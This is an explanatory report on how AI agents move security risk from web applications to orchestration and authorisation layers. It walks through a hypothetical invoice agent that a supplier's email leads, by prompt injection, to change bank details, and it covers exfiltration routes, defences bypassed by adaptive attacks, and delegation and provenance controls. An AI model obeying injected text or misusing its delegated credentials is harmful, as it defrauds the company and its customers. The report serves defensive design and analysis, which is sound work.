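# How AI agents shift attacks from web applications to orchestration and authorisation systems

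## How an agent's request differs from a web application's

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read and change things outside itself. The model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and work through mail and documents. For these jobs, agents need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other systems.

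Putting credentials in new places gives outsiders new targets. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can supply input to it or gain authority over it. Security engineers know the attack surface of web applications best. Web application defences rely on assumptions about what a request looks like, and an agent's requests break several of those assumptions.

### What protects a web application

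For each request, a web application must establish who is asking (authentication) and decide whether to allow the request (authorisation). MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, describes the usual way to handle authentication. When a user logs in, the server records the login and generates a session ID, a long random value. The browser sends the ID with every later request, and the server uses it to look up who the user is and what they may do.

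In a web application, authorisation happens in code behind a fixed address, or route. Suppose a clerk in an accounts department opens invoice 4417 in her company's finance application. A developer has already written the function behind that page. It takes an invoice number, fetches the record, and should check that the user is allowed to see it. Developers sometimes forget this check. MITRE's *CWE-862*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a message board that confirms the user is logged in and then displays whichever message they request. Any member can read another member's private messages by changing a number in the request. A developer can fix this with a single comparison between the name on the message and the name of the logged-in user, because the route always needs the same check.

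The classic attacks target different parts of this arrangement. In injection, an attacker types a fragment of code into a form field and the application passes it on as a command. Code typed into a search box, for example, can make the database return a whole table. Broken access control covers missing checks like the message board's. In session theft, an attacker intercepts the session ID, guesses it, or extracts it with a script in the victim's browser, and can then make requests as that user without logging in. All three attacks still occur. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, ranks broken access control first, injection fifth and authentication failures seventh.

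An older web attack, cross-site request forgery, comes closer to the problem with agents. A browser may attach the session ID to a request no matter which page triggered it, so a malicious page can make a visitor's browser send an order to the visitor's bank. The bank's server, as MDN explains, then treats the order as the visitor's own. The browser has ambient authority, meaning its permissions apply to everything it does, regardless of who or what prompted the action. The attack makes it a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who does not. Web developers have decent defences against this, partly because a browser can report which site a request came from, but the text an agent reads has no such label by default.

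### Five parties to one request

Suppose the clerk now has an office agent and types, "Summarise the unpaid invoices in my inbox." This request involves more parties than her click on invoice 4417. Each is a principal, meaning a person, organisation or program whose authority a request exercises. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges such principals in five layers.

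The clerk is the user, and every later action should trace back to something she delegated. The operator is her employer, which picked the model, connected the tools, supplied credentials and set the rules. The orchestrator is the main agent, which breaks the task into steps and chooses tools. Sub-agents are agents that the orchestrator starts for parts of the work. The tool endpoints, here the mail server and the finance system, are where the reading and writing happen.

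The layers can conflict. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may ask for something the operator forbids, and an operator may connect a tool that a given user has no right to use. They also don't treat the orchestrator as a trusted decision-maker, so its proposals need checking too.

The orchestrator is a model, and is distinct from the orchestration layer, which is the software that runs agents. That software assigns tasks, passes messages, loads tools, keeps memory and executes the agents' requests. An outsider can mislead the orchestrator, or break into the orchestration layer as they would any other program.

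### The invoice task, step by step

**The request and the plan.** The clerk does not name a route or a record in her sentence. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make this the central contrast with conventional distributed systems, where developers fix the sequence of calls in code. An agent assembles its sequence at run time from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found so far. Someone therefore has to grant permissions before anyone knows which operations the task will need. At this point the only credential in use is the clerk's login to the agent application, and the model's only input is her sentence and the operator's standing instructions.

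**Loading the tools.** The orchestration layer next gives the model a list of tools it can use. Agents often find and call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting to the servers that offer them. According to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. MCP calls the application that runs the agent the "host", and the host opens a separate connection to each server. Under *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the host enforces security policy, handles the user's authorisation decisions and keeps the full conversation, which no single server should be able to read. This design shields the servers from one another, but it also makes the host a valuable target for attackers.

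Each server responds with the names of its tools, a plain-language description of each, and the inputs each expects. The model reads these to choose a tool, a design that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls "model-controlled". Whoever wrote the server has therefore supplied text that can influence the agent's decisions before it opens a single email. The same specification requires host applications to distrust a tool's "annotations", which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. Descriptions are harder to handle this way because the model has to read them to choose a tool.

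To open the mailbox, the agent needs the mail service's permission. The clerk could give the agent her password, and NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, describes this as already common. The better way is to use an OAuth token, a digital credential that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, usually without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos. The owner logs in and approves the access on a server that the photo site trusts, and the printing service gets a token instead of her password.

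A token's scope is the set of operations it permits. The invoice task needs only permission to read mail. But if the operator requested permission to read and send, because another task needs both, the agent can also send mail during the invoice task. This is another case of ambient authority, but here the program that holds the authority decides for itself what to do next.

The model does not need to handle the token. It can generate a request for the inbox, and the orchestration layer can attach the credential. Alternatively, the operator can use a credential broker, a service that stores many users' tokens so that agents can act in their accounts. A broker keeps tokens out of the model's reach but stores them all in one place. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so an attacker who steals them from the broker can use them without manipulating an agent.

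To read the mail, the orchestrator now makes a tool call, which is a single agent request that makes an outside system read, write, send or run something. The mail server checks the token, finds it valid and returns forty messages. This is the same kind of check that the web application made, and it works.

The forty messages then go into the model's input, and people outside the company wrote nearly all of them. Suppose the thirty-first, apparently from a supplier, includes an instruction for accounting assistants to update the supplier's bank details before summarising anything. If the agent acts on it, this is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues give the inbox as an example of an endpoint with two roles. The agent needs authorisation to read it, and strangers can use it to reach the agent.

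An agent may properly use an invoice to determine how much the company owes, but the invoice doesn't authorise it to change bank details. Zhou and Zhang describe this more generally as information that can influence a decision without granting authority. To separate information from authority, the system needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from, which it uses to decide what that data may influence. Without that record, the model receives the clerk's sentence and the supplier's as the same kind of text.

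**Handing work to a sub-agent.** Twelve of the messages have attachments, and the orchestrator starts a sub-agent to extract the totals. This is delegation, the passing of authority from one principal to another. The clerk has already delegated to the orchestrator, so this is the second delegation in the chain. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes delegation from impersonation. A delegate keeps its own identity and openly acts for someone else. With impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the sub-agent from the clerk, so a log of the sub-agent's actions will show the clerk's name.

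The sub-agent needs only the twelve attachments. Under the rule of attenuation, each step of delegation may narrow authority but never widen it, so the orchestration layer should exchange the mail token for a narrower one, if the mail service offers one that narrow. Jones and colleagues' standard defines how to make this exchange but does not require it, and passing on the original token is less work. The sub-agent then reads the attachments, which outsiders also wrote, and returns a summary. The orchestrator can no longer trace each sentence of the summary to its sender unless the software has kept track.

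A web session has a clear owner and ends when the user logs out or the server expires it. An agent may still be acting after the user has left. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that an action can remain in a queue after its approval has expired.

The orchestrator queries the finance system to find out which invoices are unpaid. Suppose the operator connected the two with one company-wide credential that can be used to look up payments and edit supplier records. An agent acting on the thirty-first message sends a second call to change the bank details. The finance system confirms that the credential is genuine and covers supplier records, and it makes the change.

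The agent was a confused deputy, because it used the company's authority for a reason that came from a stranger. No developer forgot a check, nobody stole a session, and each system's check returned the correct result for what it was written to test.

Catching this requires examining the tool call itself. A policy enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each call. According to Surapani and colleagues, it has to establish whose authority the call exercises, for what task and through which chain of delegation, as well as whether the credential is valid. A crude version is easy to build. Since the July 2026 release, MCP requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse every call to a supplier-editing tool without opening the message. But the name alone doesn't show whether the clerk wanted the edit or an email prompted it.

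A person could also review the agent's tool calls. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it uses "should" here rather than the "must" of its binding rules. The NIST post cautions against relying on this review because people who face a stream of approval requests learn to click "allow" by reflex.

The table sets the clerk's old click beside the agent's steps.

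| Step | Who holds the credential | Who chose the action | Text that influenced the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request for invoice 4417 | The clerk's browser | The clerk, from options a developer wrote | The page in front of her |
| Request and plan | The clerk, through her login | The clerk set the goal, the orchestrator the steps | Her sentence and the operator's instructions |
| Loading tools | The orchestration layer | The operator chose the servers, the orchestrator the tools | The above, plus descriptions by the servers' authors |
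| Fetching the token | The orchestration layer or a broker | The operator requested the scope, the clerk approved it | The consent screen |
| Reading the mail | The orchestration layer or a broker | The orchestrator | The clerk's sentence, instructions and tool descriptions |
| Extracting totals | The sub-agent, or the layer on its behalf | The orchestrator, then the sub-agent | The orchestrator's instruction, the mail and the attachments |
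| Calling the finance system | The orchestration layer, with the operator's credential | The orchestrator | All of it, strangers' emails included |

### Coding agents and enterprise agents

The invoice agent is an enterprise agent, which works on mail, documents and customer records. Coding agents run in the same kind of loop but read and change different things. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists the two as separate use cases. The enterprise use case includes calendars and policy documents, and the coding use case includes automated pipelines for building and releasing software.

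A coding agent reads a repository, which stores a project's source code and its history. It also reads bug reports, the documentation of other people's libraries and the output of test runs. On a public project, almost anyone can write some of this material. The agent can change the source code and the scripts of the build system, which turns the source into a working program. Through these it may reach a package registry, the public store from which other developers' machines download components. A tampered package can therefore harm people who never used the agent, because it runs wherever somebody installs it.

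Such an agent often runs on the developer's own machine under the developer's own account. According to the NIST post, this is a problem because it lets the agent impersonate the user with very broad access and encourages people to leave long-lived keys in local files. The post suggests using a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent's commands can touch.

Limiting the scope of the agent's tokens would protect the clerk more than a sandbox would, because her agent does its damage inside the mail server and the finance system, using credentials those systems accept. An enterprise agent like hers can send messages, edit records and perhaps start payments, and an outsider can put text in front of it by writing to the company. The likely harms are leaked data and false transactions, which would mostly hurt the company and its customers.

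An attack that passes through a coding agent may target build systems or registries, which security teams worried about long before agents came into use. OWASP's 2025 ranking places software supply chain failures third, a category that covers dependencies, build systems and distribution channels. The category appeared least often in the test data but had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact.

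### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who write about a "shift" to agents tend to run three claims together.

Agents add new points of attack, as the design of the invoice task shows. An outsider could supply input or gain authority through tool descriptions, incoming mail, a sub-agent's summary or a broker holding many tokens. The clerk's click on invoice 4417 involved none of these. Experiments are needed to determine how easily an attack at any of these points succeeds.

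Only incidents can show that attackers now use these points, and they must be described in enough detail to tell what the intruder did, because the categories overlap. OAuth tokens are much older than today's agents, and a thief who takes one from an agent's broker may use it exactly as he would one from a photo-printing service. Software for AI also has ordinary web flaws. MITRE's entry on missing authorisation marks the weakness as often prevalent in AI products, and its real cases include a WordPress chatbot plugin that let callers retrieve an API key because it never checked their authorisation. An attacker who uses that flaw has broken into a web application and obtained a credential for an AI service, so two analysts could correctly file the incident under different headings.

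The last claim is that attacks on web applications have declined. Testing it requires counts of intrusions over several years, using a consistent definition. The OWASP ranking can't supply them because it measures how many tested applications contain a flaw, not how often attackers exploit it. It does show that the flaws still exist. Attacks through agents could also multiply while attacks on web applications held steady or grew more slowly, which would raise the agents' share of the total even if no attacker had given up on the web.

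## Theory: why delegated authority can be misused

In the invoice task, a stranger's email led an agent to change a supplier's bank details, and no check failed. The general argument for why this can happen has three premises.

1. An agent holds authority over other systems.
2. It reads text that other people wrote.
3. It cannot reliably separate instructions from data in that text.

If all three are true, whoever writes the text may be able to use the agent's authority. This argument shows only that a path for attack exists, and experiments are needed to measure how often such attacks succeed. Most of the reasoning is older than language models.

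### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under least privilege, each program and user works with the fewest permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Under complete mediation, the system checks authority on every access to every object. They concluded that designers therefore need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which matters a great deal for agents. They also distrusted shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

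Both principles are harder to apply to agents. Least privilege requires someone to know what the job needs, but an agent works that out as it goes. As complete mediation requires, the finance system did check the call that changed the bank details, but it could identify only the credential holder as the source. Nothing in the request showed that an email had prompted it.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's optional debugging output.

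Tymshare's staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write there, which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

A user learned the name BILL and supplied it as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

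Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code was correct until the staff added the licence.

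According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources, and separate mechanisms handled authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

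The invoice agent has the same structure. It draws authority from both the clerk's mail token and the company-wide finance credential, and a stranger's text determined how it used the finance credential. Surapani and colleagues note three differences from the classic case. A model's choices are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, the chain of authority runs through several people and systems, and the attacker's request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit parameter. The attacker also needs less access than the culprit at Tymshare, who had to be able to use the compiler, because a bogus supplier needs only the clerk's email address.

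### Capabilities, and misuse within their limits

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object it names. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability to supply, so the attack could not start and the compiler would not need to inspect file names.

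For the invoice task, the orchestration layer could give the agent only two capabilities, one for reading the clerk's inbox and one for looking up payments. The thirty-first message could still contain a request to change the supplier's record, but the agent would have no capability to change it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a strict capability design leaves no channel for untrusted content to exploit unrelated authority. They found no agent framework that enforces such a design all the way from the user to the tool.

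That claim depends heavily on the word "unrelated". Capabilities would have protected Tymshare because the compiler's programmers had already decided where each output should go and only lacked a way to express that in code. A model selects how to use its capabilities while it reads, so an attacker's text can influence the selection.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay whatever is due, and gives it a capability to pay up to £5,000 to any approved supplier. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could write a message that persuades the agent to pay a £2,000 invoice twice. The capability would allow both payments, although its limits would still cap the loss and restrict who can receive the money. A narrower capability could cover one invoice and one amount, but somebody would first have to decide which invoices are genuine, which is much of the work the clerk wanted to hand over.

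Capabilities also govern each access separately. If an agent has permission to read a confidential file and permission to send email, a policy that checks each call on its own will let the agent send the file by email. Surapani and colleagues describe a related problem, aggregation, in which an assistant with access to a person's calendar, location, email and contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals.

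### Objections to the premises

An attacker who steers the model can use a token even if the model can't reach it, which answers one objection to the first premise. A broker or the orchestration layer often keeps the tokens out of the model's reach, but the software still attaches a token to the calls the model proposes.

A better objection is that many tasks need little authority or none. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined that term, calls this mode "very smart". The first premise doesn't hold for tasks that need no account, but the clerk's task needs two accounts. Narrower tokens would help her, but Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope, such as permission to read files, does not specify which documents the task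 concerns or that the permission should end with the task.

An operator can try to make the second premise false by controlling what the agent reads. Meta's design guidance *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an internal coding agent that reads only material from approved authors. This could work for a company's own code, but it suits an inbox poorly because people use email partly to hear from strangers.

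Text from outsiders can also reach an agent by less obvious routes, such as tool descriptions and the agent's own memory. If an agent saves a note from a supplier's email in March, the note may look like trusted internal information when the agent retrieves it in June. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that stored text should keep a label showing its untrusted source.

The third premise is the most disputed. Optimists can cite SQL injection, an attack on databases through form fields, as a precedent. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. An equivalent fix might be enough for models.

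David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models have no inherent boundary between instructions and data. A database engine handles commands and values differently by design, whereas a language model receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's tool scores CVs and a candidate hides the words "approve this CV for interview" in one, the model has no separate channel that marks those words as data. Developers can tag outside text or train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but these methods try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

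David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classic confused deputy, but with a model they can realistically only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be a bad choice for that system.

The point about tokens shows that a model has to learn to tell instructions from data, with nothing in the design to enforce the difference. How often the model will make mistakes is a separate question, and better training could make them rare. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind SQL injection has.

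Rare failures matter when an attacker can keep trying. Willison, in another post, dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that is a failing grade in web security. If each malicious email had an independent one-in-twenty chance of success, an attacker who sent twenty would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can learn from the ones that fail. Willison reports that in October 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks this way got past twelve published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

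Another reply to the third premise is that people can be fooled too, as when a clerk accepts a forged invoice. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has set the goal of making an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison objects that a colleague faces consequences for abusing that trust and an AI system does not. Scale is also a problem, because a message that fools one company's agent may work on every other agent that runs the same model.

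David C also claims that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites because a decade of breaches led to safer defaults, but the post gives no counts for the decline. David C fears that AI applications will go through a similar wave of breaches.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow when a policy enforcement point can refuse the call. The argument therefore applies most strongly to agents whose calls are unchecked or checked only for a valid credential.

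### Two graphs for one tool call

To refuse the right calls, a policy enforcement point needs two kinds of information, which Surapani and colleagues represent as separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. Here is the invoice task in both graphs.

| Step | Delegation graph | Provenance graph |
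|---|---|---|
| The operator connects the finance system | The operator gives the agent a credential for looking up payments and editing supplier records | The operator's instructions enter the model's input |
| The clerk makes her request | The clerk delegates reading her mail and finding unpaid invoices | Her sentence enters as a user's instruction |
| The agent reads the thirty-first message | Nothing changes, because the supplier holds no authority | The supplier's text enters as output from the mail tool |
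| The agent looks up payments | The credential and the clerk's request both cover this | The call traces back to the clerk's sentence |
| The agent changes the bank details | The credential covers this, but the clerk's request does not | The call traces back to the supplier's text |

Authority is misused at the last step, when the agent uses the operator's credential to make a write prompted by text that entered as data. Reading the message did no harm in itself. The supplier does not appear in the delegation graph. The mail server, which has two roles, appears in both graphs.

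A good delegation graph would be enough in this case. If the software had kept the limits of the clerk's request, it could have refused the edit without knowing anything about the email. In Surapani and colleagues' version of the example, the damage happens because the orchestrator hands work to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit.

But suppose the clerk had asked the agent to update supplier records from the month's mail. Her delegation would then cover the edit, and only provenance could distinguish a genuine change from a fraudulent one. Using provenance this way also requires a policy on what each source may decide. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a trusted directory that can supply evidence of who an authorised recipient is but cannot approve sending that person anything more. Similarly, a finance department might accept new bank details only from a register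 that its staff have verified.

Provenance tracking also involves a trade-off between security and interruptions. After the agent has read forty messages, nearly everything it writes depends partly on strangers' text, including the summary the clerk asked for. Surapani and colleagues propose requiring fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted content writes anything. This causes many interruptions if the agent writes often, but looser rules give an attacker more opportunities. They offer their notation as a shared vocabulary for comparing controls, not as a formal model that could prove a system safe.

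### Delegation and scope as relations

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the delegation side a more exact form. They store permissions as relations between users, agents and resources, and the system looks up those relations each time an agent asks for something. An agent gets access only where three conditions overlap:

- A user who may access the resource has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents.
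- The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project, where that access is permissible.
- The resource lies within the scope of the delegation.

In the paper's example, a user called bob may view a folder that belongs to the engineering scope. He delegates to agent1 for one hour, and the agent can view the folder once it opens a session in that scope. When the hour runs out or someone removes the session, the overlap is empty and the agent loses access at the next check. A conventional token does not adapt like this because its contents are fixed once a server issues it.

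The relations can also let a user delegate only some of her permissions, require approval from several people, or limit how many times the authority can be passed on. A depth limit of zero stops the agent from delegating onward, and a limit of one lets the chain extend by one more agent.

Attenuation is harder to define in general. To enforce it, software must determine which of two scopes is narrower, and it isn't obvious whether permission to edit one budget is narrower than permission to read all of them. Ibrahim and Li leave that ordering to be defined separately for each field of use.

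The basic rules can also fail when one agent serves several people, because they require only that some permitted user has delegated to the agent. Suppose alice, who may not view the folder, also delegates to agent1, which opens a session for her in the engineering scope. Under these rules alone, the agent could still pass the check because bob's delegation is valid. An operator could avoid this by giving each user's agent a separate identity, or by adding a condition that ties the session to the user who started it.

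### What an intersection removes

The same danger is greater when a shared agent has its own broad credential. If one agent serves a clerk, a payroll officer and a treasurer, its credential has to cover their combined permissions to be useful to all three. The alternative is to allow, for each request, only actions that the user may take, the operator allows agents to take, and the task needs.

| Operation | Clerk | Payroll officer | Treasurer | Operator allows agents | Invoice task needs |
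|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit supplier records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read salaries | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Send payments | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Together, the three users' columns contain all five operations. An outsider who steers the agent through the clerk's inbox can therefore try to read salaries or send payments, which the clerk could not do herself.

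The intersection for the clerk's request contains two operations, reading mail and looking up payments. Her own permissions rule out reading salaries and sending payments, and the task limit rules out editing supplier records. The operator's limit removes nothing more in her case, but it would stop the agent from sending payments for the treasurer. A real system would run this calculation on pairs of operations and objects, since the clerk's agent should be able to read her mailbox but not the treasurer's.

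If the clerk instead asks the agent to update supplier records from her mail, the task column changes and the intersection grows to three operations, which allow a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details. The intersection still protects the salaries and payments, but it allows fraudulent edits to supplier records as well as legitimate ones.

The result also depends on whether the model or other software fills in the task column. If the model does so after reading the mail, an attacker's message can widen the task and the permissions with it. Software could set the task from the clerk's sentence before the agent opens anything, but it may then omit an operation the agent later needs. Surapani and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that derive permissions from natural language, because a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended.

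### Rules that forbid dangerous combinations

Some designers skip this calculation and instead restrict what an agent may combine. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose information it processes, a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that has read a supplier's message may not edit the company's records, because the supplier may not.

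Taken literally, the rule would also stop the clerk's task, because the supplier has no right to look up payments or read her other mail. Developers would have to divide the work. A model without tools could read each message and return only an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary code could compare these with the payment records. This would keep the supplier's instructions away from the finance credential, though the amount could still be false.

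Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

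Some means of external communication are easy to overlook. An agent with no email tool can still leak data if it can load an image from the web, because the image's address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. In the invoice task, the agent changed a record inside the company's finance system and sent nothing out. An operator could remove all external communication and still lose money to the false bank details. Willison later acknowledged that the trifecta leaves out such attacks, some of them worse than data theft.

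Meta's Rule of Two closes this gap by widening the third ability. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human approval or another reliable check. The clerk's agent has all three, so it should not be able to edit supplier records on its own. Its operator could remove its ability to edit them or require a person to confirm each change, though here too the person might approve by reflex.

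Willison also objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs combined with the power to change state. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for instance inside a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is consistent, but it means the rule's protection depends on how well the operator judges which systems are sensitive.

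Memory also complicates the rule, which applies to one session at a time. One session might read a stranger's email and save a note, and a later session with access to the finance system might read that note. Both sessions look acceptable unless the operator treats the note as untrusted input. A summary passed between two agents raises the same problem.

An attacker can also do harm through the agent's answer alone. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome, which the rule does not address. But a false invoice summary could have large consequences. If the thirty-first message leads the agent to report a false account number and the clerk pays into it, the company loses the money even though the agent only read and summarised.

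None of these rules addresses stolen credentials, because a thief who takes a bearer token from a broker needs only the first premise to hold. The damage depends on the token's scope, how soon it expires, and whether the receiving system also requires proof that the sender holds a matching key.

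## Measurements of deployed agents: how many, with what permissions, how exposed

Nobody keeps a register of deployed agents. Researchers instead count the traces that agents leave in public, and software development leaves the most.

### Coding agents

On GitHub, the largest host of source code, developers propose changes to a project by opening pull requests, which others can review before accepting them. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That came to 110 million pull requests, about six times the number in March. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figures come from GitHub's Octoverse report. GitHub sells a coding agent, so counts by outsiders are a useful check.

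These counts also show rapid growth, but from a lower level. Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), estimated that 22% to 29% of the more than 120,000 projects they examined had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) applied the same detection rules to newer projects and found adoption more than twice as high, with strong signs that the rules still missed some agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Excluding conventional bots, the share of commits credited to AI in the projects it tracked rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

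The numbers differ so much partly because they have different denominators. A project can adopt an agent and still use it for only a few of its changes.

Company statements about "AI-written code" are less useful for measuring deployed agents. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, and that its engineers still had to approve that code. The same article cites a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The survey's 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure would include code completion in an editor, which needs no credentials and takes no action of its own.

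The best evidence from inside companies is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. This could matter for security, because the reviewer is often the person best placed to notice a tampered change.

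### Agents in other office work

There is less evidence on agents like the clerk's. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compiles usage figures from several AI companies. In November 2025, computer and mathematical work made up 52% of the use of Anthropic's programming interface, which developers use to build their own applications, and office and administrative work 15%. Not all of that use was by agents.

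Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in deployment. Of the 69 answers to a question about what the agents were for, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services. The survey can't show what share of companies use agents, because everyone in it already worked on them.

### Counting the tools

Stein's main contribution is a census of the tools that MCP servers offer. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). The census also covered Smithery, a public registry of servers.

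This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used a language model to discard documentation and unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. These servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model then put each tool into one of three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

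The best-known result is that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. Writers often misquote this. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026), for example, gives it as a share "of all tools", but most published tools are not action tools.

| Class of tool | Share of the 177,436 tools | Share of downloads over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
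| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Only 3,854 of the servers, offering 42,498 tools, had download figures. Stein also had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a browser-control server only to take screenshots, its clicking and typing tools count as used too. Download figures leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors inside commercial chatbots. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies use in routine production.

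The direction of the trend is still plausible. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The move towards action tools was at least as strong among servers published by registered companies, where the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove much of the change. These are hard to restrict by name, because a tool called "click" can open a help page or approve a payment.

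The "action" label covers tools that do anything from editing a file to making a payment. Most action tools support work of moderate consequence, such as administering computer systems, but financial tools carry higher stakes. The number of servers with a tool that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is hard to reverse.

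### What agents have permission to do

A published tool shows what an agent could do if an operator connected it. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected to 100 popular servers and collected details of 1,856 tools. About 44% of the tools operated an outside platform, 7% reached a database, 6% reached files and 5% ran commands in a terminal. Only 325 came with the optional annotations about their behaviour, so a policy enforcement point that relied on these annotations would lack the information it needed for more than four in five tools.

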